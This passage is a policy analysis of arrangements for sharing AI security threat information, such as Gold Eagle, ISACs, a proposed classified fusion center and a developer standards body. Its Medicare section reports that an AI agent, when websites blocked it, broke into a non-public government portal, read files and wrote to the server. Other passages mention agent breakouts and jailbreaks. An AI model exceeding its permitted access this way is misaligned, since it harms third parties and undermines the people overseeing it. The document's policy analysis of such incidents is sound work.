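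Anyone can report a flaw, including independent researchers. The new software checks reports for validity and removes duplicates. A report that meets CISA's requirements then becomes a case in VINCE, an existing system run with Carnegie Mellon University, where the person who found the flaw and the maintainers of the affected software can work on a fix. A team of government and industry engineers sets priorities. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that officials also planned to search for flaws with closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

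A hypothetical example shows why sorting reports could matter. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive in a week, of which 300 are duplicates and 200 are wrong. Of the 500 real flaws that remain, 50 are dangerous, and there are enough volunteers to fix 100. If the volunteers fix flaws in the order they arrive, they will fix about 10 of the dangerous ones. If someone ranks the flaws by danger first, they can fix all 50. The clearinghouse can't supply more volunteers, though, so 400 flaws will remain either way, and more will arrive the following week.

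In August, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that outside experts similarly thought the government's promises were overblown but the program could help organizations decide what to fix first.

The members are mostly unknown. Anthropic has said it will take part and has promised officials early access to its reports on hackers. The administration had not named any participating AI company by the launch, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, a Reuters story, lists developers of open-source AI models among the other members, while the White House mentioned open-source software partners, a much broader group. Open-source developers matter because volunteers maintain much of the code infrastructure companies depend on, and AI-generated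 bug reports have overwhelmed many of those volunteers.

In July the White House said Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking flaws, and officials told reporters they were still building a way to distribute the information without leaks. A leak could be serious because a list of unpatched flaws in power grid software would help attackers as much as defenders. Neither the White House nor CISA appears to have published how many flaws the group has validated, how many of them software makers have fixed, or how long the fixes took.

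According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the 2015 sharing law can protect participants from lawsuits and regulatory enforcement. Wiley advised companies unsure whether the law covered everything they did through Gold Eagle to consult lawyers, and suggested that contracts might fill some of the gaps. The law will expire on December 11 unless Congress acts, and a senior official told reporters in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if that happened.

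Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reported one lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting flaws. The law may protect the act of sharing without excusing the flaw. For example, a bank that reported a weakness six months after finding it might still have to explain the delay if thieves had used it to steal customers' data. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), bank regulators might also eventually mention the program in their guidance, which would make a voluntary service feel less voluntary.

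The Gold Eagle clearinghouse does the first job, warning others. Trump listed protecting American intellectual property from theft as one aim of his order, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. But the clearinghouse deals with software flaws, so it would help a developer only if its own computers ran the flawed software. It would not warn Anthropic that a foreign intelligence service was trying to recruit one of its engineers.

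It doesn't cover breakouts like the one at Hugging Face either, because companies still have to report active attacks through existing channels. The White House's AI task force is working on that problem. At a November 12 meeting, its vice chair, Emil Michael, discussed progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Experts said that without CISA, the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

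### Using the ISACs that already exist

IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, an early reply to the Action Plan from the technology industry's center, argued against creating a new center. It described AI as one of many tools attackers use, and noted that nobody has created an ISAC for phishing or customized malware because the existing centers look at threats as a whole. The IT-ISAC said that it already discussed AI threats in its technical committee and special interest groups, and that other sectors' centers were watching them too. Officials could immediately share any intelligence about AI-driven attacks through these channels, it argued.

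The IT-ISAC has an interest in preventing a rival, but its record supports part of the argument. Developers could start as the food companies did, in a closed group that uses the center's staff and tools, and separate later if they outgrow it. Meserole also told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions.

The argument is strongest for attackers who use AI to do familiar things. A bank that receives a fake invoice needs to know the sender's address and the trick, whether a person or a model wrote the message. The argument is weaker for dangers that only developers see, such as a new way to make a model ignore its safeguards. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told CyberScoop it was too early to tell whether phishing with AI would turn out to be "still phishing" or whether AI would do something different enough to need new kinds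 of sharing.

### A classified center for weapons risks

Hersman proposes a permanent classified channel, called an AI Threat Fusion Center, that would deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Agencies would explain how hostile groups try to obtain such weapons, and developers would report suspicious user behavior with sensitive details removed.

Suppose several accounts ask a model about unusual laboratory equipment, and the developer can't tell whether they belong to students or a foreign weapons program. If the developer shared the requests, an agency that knows which equipment the program lacks might recognize the pattern. The developer could then close the accounts and look for others like them. The agency's information would also help the developer base its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, on real threats instead of guesses.

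Hersman argues that cyberattacks are common enough for governments and companies to have learned how to share information about them, while biological attacks are rare and have no equivalent channel. But because attacks are rare, her proposed center for biological weapons could, like the first food ISAC, go long stretches without a confirmed threat. Reports of suspicious users might keep it busy, but most of its work would be false alarms, and Hersman doesn't estimate how many there would be.

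She wants the center to work alongside the others. ISACs would still handle ordinary cyber incidents, and CAISI and the Forum would continue their unclassified work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, has separately proposed a similar federal "fusion point" for information about AI risk. Gold Eagle focuses on software flaws, so it meets little of the need she describes. Trust is another obstacle, because the government had forced Anthropic to take two models offline just before she wrote.

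### A standards body run by the developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a different kind of organization, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In September, people familiar with the plan told The Information that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

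The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Incident reporting differs from threat sharing. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, incident reporting means a company telling a regulator or oversight body, within a set time, about something that has already happened. Information usually flows only from the company to the authority.

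A reporting rule could still help warn others. If the authority had required its members to report a breakout within three days, OpenAI and the other developers might not have taken weeks or months to disclose theirs. Someone would still have to pass the report on to the victim. The rule would do little against theft, because the thief would already have the model by the time the company reported it stolen.

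The companies modeled the plan on FINRA, which polices American brokerage firms. But federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. FINRA can fine members or expel them from the business. The developers have not said what their authority could do to a member that broke its rules. Without a legal duty to belong, a company could leave to avoid a penalty.

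### How the arrangements compare

The table describes the six arrangements as they stood in early December 2026. Only the Forum's agreement, Gold Eagle and the IT-ISAC were operating.

| Arrangement | Host | Members | Information shared | Classified access | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC (planned) | DHS leads the planning; no host announced | Undecided | AI security threats | Undecided | Probably the 2015 sharing law |
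| Frontier Model Forum agreement | The Forum, a nonprofit | Six developers | Model weaknesses, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | None announced | Private contract |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA and the Defense Department | Developers, infrastructure operators and open-source partners, mostly unnamed | Software flaws and patches | None announced for members | The 2015 sharing law |
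| Existing ISACs, such as the IT-ISAC | The industries themselves | Companies in each sector | Attackers' methods, including their use of AI | Cleared representatives can attend government briefings | The 2015 sharing law |
| AI Threat Fusion Center (proposed) | A government partnership with developers; host undecided | Agencies and frontier developers | Secret intelligence on weapons and reports of suspicious users | Yes, in both directions | Hersman says existing bodies lack the necessary authority |
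| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Its founders at first | Safety incidents and test standards | None reported | Not set out |

The 2015 law also covers companies that share cyber threat information directly with each other, so it may protect some of what the Forum's members exchange under their private contract. It is less clear that the law covers information about a biological capability or a jailbreak unrelated to hacking.

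Who a developer should warn depends on what it has found. The next table leaves out contacting the victim or the software maker directly, which is often the fastest step.

| What a developer discovers | Where it could go in December 2026 | Who would probably hear |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in widely used software | Gold Eagle, or an industry program such as the Linux Foundation's Akrites | The software's maintainers, then its users |
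| A new jailbreak | The Forum, if the developer is a member | The other five members |
| An attempt to steal its model | The Forum, or NSA's AI security center | Other members, or NSA |
| Its own agent attacking another company | The government's general incident reporting channels | Agencies, and whomever they decide to warn |
| A user who may be building a weapon | Law enforcement, or the developer's own contacts in government | The agency it chooses |

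A developer outside the Forum has fewer choices. If NSA's center learns that hackers plan to attack all the frontier developers, it can warn its few partners, but the public doesn't know which developers would be left out. An AI-ISAC open to every frontier developer could pass on an unclassified version of the warning the same day. This may be the most useful job left for the AI-ISAC, which DHS is still designing, because Gold Eagle has already taken on software flaws and the older ISACs cover attackers who use AI against other industries.

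## What the record predicts for a frontier AI partnership

A partnership for AI developers would have some, but not all, of the conditions that helped earlier partnerships. The offshore oil industry cooperated well on accidents but poorly on hacking, so the table scores an AI partnership on each separately. It uses the same six characteristics and 0-to-2 scale as the 2006 comparison of four sectors, and the scores are again judgments.

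| Characteristic | Protecting developers from theft | Warning outsiders about a developer's own agents |
|---|---|---|
| Few and similar companies | 2 | 1 |
| Shared, specific threat | 2 | 1 |
| Earlier regulation | 0 | 0 |
| Strong association | 1 | 1 |
| Harm falls on the company | 1 | 0 |
| Trusted agency | 1 | 1 |
| Total (of 12) | 7 | 4 |

Frontier AI comes close to the water sector's 8 on theft, because a handful of developers build similar products and fear the same few foreign governments. It is nearer to health care's 3 on warning outsiders, because the harm would fall mostly on thousands of dissimilar organizations. The Frontier Model Forum is a capable association, but it has only six members and is no longer the only candidate. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes another group's plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange.

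The ranking depends heavily on the row for missing regulation. Without it, theft protection scores 7 out of 10 and moves ahead of water, which scores 6.

None of the six characteristics covers rivalry between companies, so both totals are probably too high. A developer that admits a weakness reveals it to companies that sell nearly the same product. In 2010, officials gave their worst rating to information technology, the sector most like AI.

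Antitrust officials don't seem inclined to make cooperation easier with a special exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". A 2014 federal policy statement already says properly designed sharing of technical threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may agree to delay a dangerous model.

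### A year of disputes with the government

The score of 1 for a trusted agency is the most debatable. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and two lawsuits were still open in early May. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to run CAISI, but lost the job after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic.

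On June 12, the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. Anthropic said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak that did not work in general. It restored both models on June 30, after reaching an agreement with officials. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went along, and says that trust is "running low". She is arguing for a new center, so she has a reason to stress the problem. Still, a company may hesitate to tell officials about a jailbreak if one can take its product off the market for 18 days.

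Yet the companies kept taking part. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments. Anthropic signed its new agreement while it was still in a dispute with the Pentagon, and some of its engineers later worked at the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department.

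On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, none of which is a channel for threat warnings. It is better evidence that developers will join an arrangement when the White House asks than that they trust officials with bad news.

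### How OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach

A breach in Australia shows how voluntary notification can work when the news reflects badly on the developer. On June 18, OpenAI researchers asked an internal model to study public spending on medicine. When websites blocked its requests, the model found a way into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It read non-public files and wrote files to the server, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had seen patient records.

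The delay can be broken into stages using emails that the government gave to parliament in November. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time.

| Period | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
| From that record until OpenAI's email to the Australian agency | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
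| From the email until the agency took the portal offline | September 10 to 15 | 5 |
| Total | June 19 to September 15 | 88 |

The email was specific enough to act on. OpenAI explained how the model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, and offered supporting evidence. But the company sent it to a mailbox for tips from the public, where the agency, Services Australia, first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it for nine days.

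Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

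A rule requiring notice within three days would have saved about 26 of the 88 days. The longest delay came before OpenAI noticed anything, and only better monitoring of its agents could have shortened that delay. A legal deadline also doesn't guarantee prompt notice. Services Australia took 50 days or more to report 117 of its 165 notifiable data breaches to the privacy regulator, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The agency was slower with most of its breaches than OpenAI was with this one, although it was reporting to a regulator and OpenAI was telling a victim.

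An official at Services Australia also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

On November 10, Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. The recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said legislation planned for 2027 would require it. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome such a law and acknowledged that notifying victims was currently at their discretion.

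This is one case, and OpenAI and Services Australia apparently had no standing channel that a partnership could have improved. The case does count against the simplest version of the underfunding argument, which would predict silence. OpenAI told the agency about a breach that might have stayed hidden, and it has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents with its agents. But by September it was already under heavy scrutiny over Hugging Face, so its behavior then may not show what a developer would do under less scrutiny.

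### What the four views predict

Advocates of the four views have mostly not made forecasts about AI, so the table extends their arguments.

| View | Participation | Candor about a developer's own breaches | Classified information | Measured hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector councils | Nearly all major developers join once legal protection is settled | Improves in private meetings first | Regular briefings for cleared representatives | Joint plans come first, and gains follow slowly |
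| Voluntary partnership underfunds security | High, because joining is cheap | Slow, unless the news is about to come out anyway | Changes spending only when it reveals a risk to the company | Stops at what protects the developer's own revenue |
| Classified executive forums | A few chief executives | Frank in the room and invisible outside it | Plentiful but occasional | One or two expensive changes that several developers make together |
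| Daily working-level exchange | Uneven, depending on staff | Quick on technical details, unless lawyers intervene | Mostly unclassified versions of secret reports | Faster repairs |

A fair test of councils requires the conditions their supporters call for. If Congress passes a long extension of the 2015 sharing law and DHS opens a private forum for developers by mid-2027, victims should learn of breakouts much faster by the end of that year. The supporters' case would be weaker if developers still took weeks to warn victims, or if outside researchers still found many of the breakouts first. If the law lapses or DHS never opens the forum, the supporters' view will remain untested, although two more years of delay would weaken the case for depending on DHS.

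The underfunding view would be weaker if developers reported nearly all their breakouts within days without being legally required to, and paid for protections that mostly benefit other people. OpenAI made the reporting easier to check in September, when it reportedly promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Evidence from Australia after its law takes effect won't count, because companies will then be obeying a rule.

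The case for executive forums is the hardest to refute because their successes may be secret. The BIOS project took about nine months, so a forum that began meeting in early 2027 would have time to produce something similar. If outsiders cannot identify a security change that at least three developers made after a classified briefing, such as stronger hardware protection for model weights, the case for them will have gone another year without support. A secret success would still be possible, but officials could describe the change without revealing the threat behind it.

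A repeat of the 2011 defense pilot's result would weaken the case for daily exchange. After a year of regular contact, a developer could count how many of NSA's warnings were new to it. If two in 52 were new, as in the pilot, and repairs were no faster than before, it would be hard to argue that engineers at the largest developers needed the channel.

The record suggests that participation will be high and candor weak. All the major developers will probably belong to some partnership by the end of 2027, and a few will receive classified warnings. They will probably share jailbreaks more readily than incidents in which their own models escaped containment. Unless someone starts measuring, the public will have no evidence of whether the developers' systems became harder to break into.

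### Where the comparison with other sectors may fail

AI shortens the time in which a warning is useful. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly found flaw and now take about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. His figures are rough, but if the second is close to right, the 36 hours that OpenAI's email sat unread would be far too long, and the monthly briefings and months-long clearances of older partnerships would be even less useful. Meserole argues, however, that recent AI capabilities have followed long-standing trends and should not have surprised officials. A partnership could therefore plan for the next models before they arrive.

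A single theft could also cause most of the damage, whereas ISACs are designed for attacks that spread the damage across many victims, because their warnings help those attacked after the first. If a gang attacks six hospitals in turn and each loses 10 units, a warning after the first attack can prevent 50 of the 60 units of damage. If spies instead target six AI developers with similar models, the first stolen model might be worth 50 units to them and each of the other five only 2 more. A warning after the first theft would then prevent only 10 of the 60. An AI partnership would therefore need members to report failed attempts and suspicious approaches, which companies can easily dismiss as too minor to mention.

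Developers are sources of danger as well as victims. A hospital that reports an intrusion to its ISAC can stay anonymous because other members only need to know how the attacker got in. When the intruder is a developer's own agent, the victim needs to know whose agent it was and what it did, and most of the evidence is in the developer's records. The offshore oil companies report accidents that can hurt other people, so they may be a better model for such reports than banks or hospitals, and they had a regulator.

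Finally, the members are richer than the agencies that would help them. In October, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for misbehaving agents. Two days of that spending is about what CISA spends in a month on its automated indicator program. The search used around 7,000 specialized chips, and few agencies could check a search like that, let alone repeat it.

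NSA can still offer AI developers intelligence they can't buy, such as a foreign spy agency's plans. The developers' security teams are much newer than those of Lockheed Martin or Northrop Grumman, so the results of the 2011 pilot may understate how much the developers would learn about espionage.

### Choosing a host

| Possible host | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | The ANCHOR-CI legal framework and links to other sectors | Heavy staff losses, and no access to Mythos Preview in April |
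| NSA | Its own intelligence and cleared analysts | It also exploits software flaws, and its parent department designated Anthropic a risk |
| CAISI | Testing agreements with five developers | No permanent legal standing, and a director who lasted four days |
| An industry nonprofit | Control by members and some protection from political turnover | No intelligence of its own, and possible exclusion of rivals |

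The record supports having an industry body host the partnership, with government agencies connected to it. Staff turnover at DHS frustrated industry bodies in 2006, and the food companies did better after they settled inside the IT-ISAC. A nonprofit host could keep its analysts through a change of administration, while NSA supplied warnings and CISA passed them on to other sectors. But the host could not force members to tell the truth, so it could not replace a reporting rule for breakouts.

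### Engineers, executives and give-to-get rules

The Medicare case gives a reason to prefer contact between engineers. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, HeadTopics reports. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach then, but their meeting did not get the warning through. A named security engineer at each organization, with a phone number that someone answers at night, might have prevented most of the five-day delay after the email.

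Executives would still matter for expensive decisions, such as rebuilding the data centers that hold model weights. Officials could brief them under one-day clearances, as they did for the ESF. A few cleared engineers at each developer could ask NSA questions, but most warnings would have to be unclassified.

Give-to-get rules suit frontier developers better than they suit most sectors. The members are all large and all see jailbreaks and attempted thefts, so each would have something to report. With six members and the numbers from the earlier example, a company that reports gains 5 units from the others and loses 3, for a net gain of 2, while a silent company gets nothing.

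A developer is better off not reporting an incident if the news is embarrassing enough. If admitting a breakout lost it 8 units through lawsuits and bad press, it would be 3 units worse off than if it had said nothing and lost access. It could even keep its access by reporting a few jailbreaks and staying quiet about the breakout. A give-to-get rule therefore works well for collecting technical reports but poorly for collecting embarrassing admissions. Australia may try a different incentive for those admissions, since HeadTopics reports that companies making timely reports are expected to receive some protection from penalties.

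The rule should also cover any frontier developer willing to report. A group of six that withheld security warnings from xAI or a new competitor would invite the antitrust trouble its members want to avoid and leave the excluded developer an easy target for thieves.

### Measuring before the launch

DHS has not launched the AI-ISAC, so it can still record a baseline. The simplest measure of candor is the number of days between when a developer discovers an incident and when it notifies the victim. In the Medicare case, this was at least 29 days, because OpenAI's team had recorded the breach by August 12 and may have known earlier. OpenAI could publish the same figure for each of the more than 100 organizations it has notified, without naming them. The number of days between each incident and its discovery would show whether monitoring was improving.

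To measure hardening, testers could try to gain access to a protected model at each developer before the partnership launches and again a year later. Six companies are too few for random assignment to give a clear answer, but they could join a few months apart, with those still waiting as the comparison group. Developers would want the results kept secret, so an outside auditor, which the White House accord already calls for, could publish only the combined change across all six.
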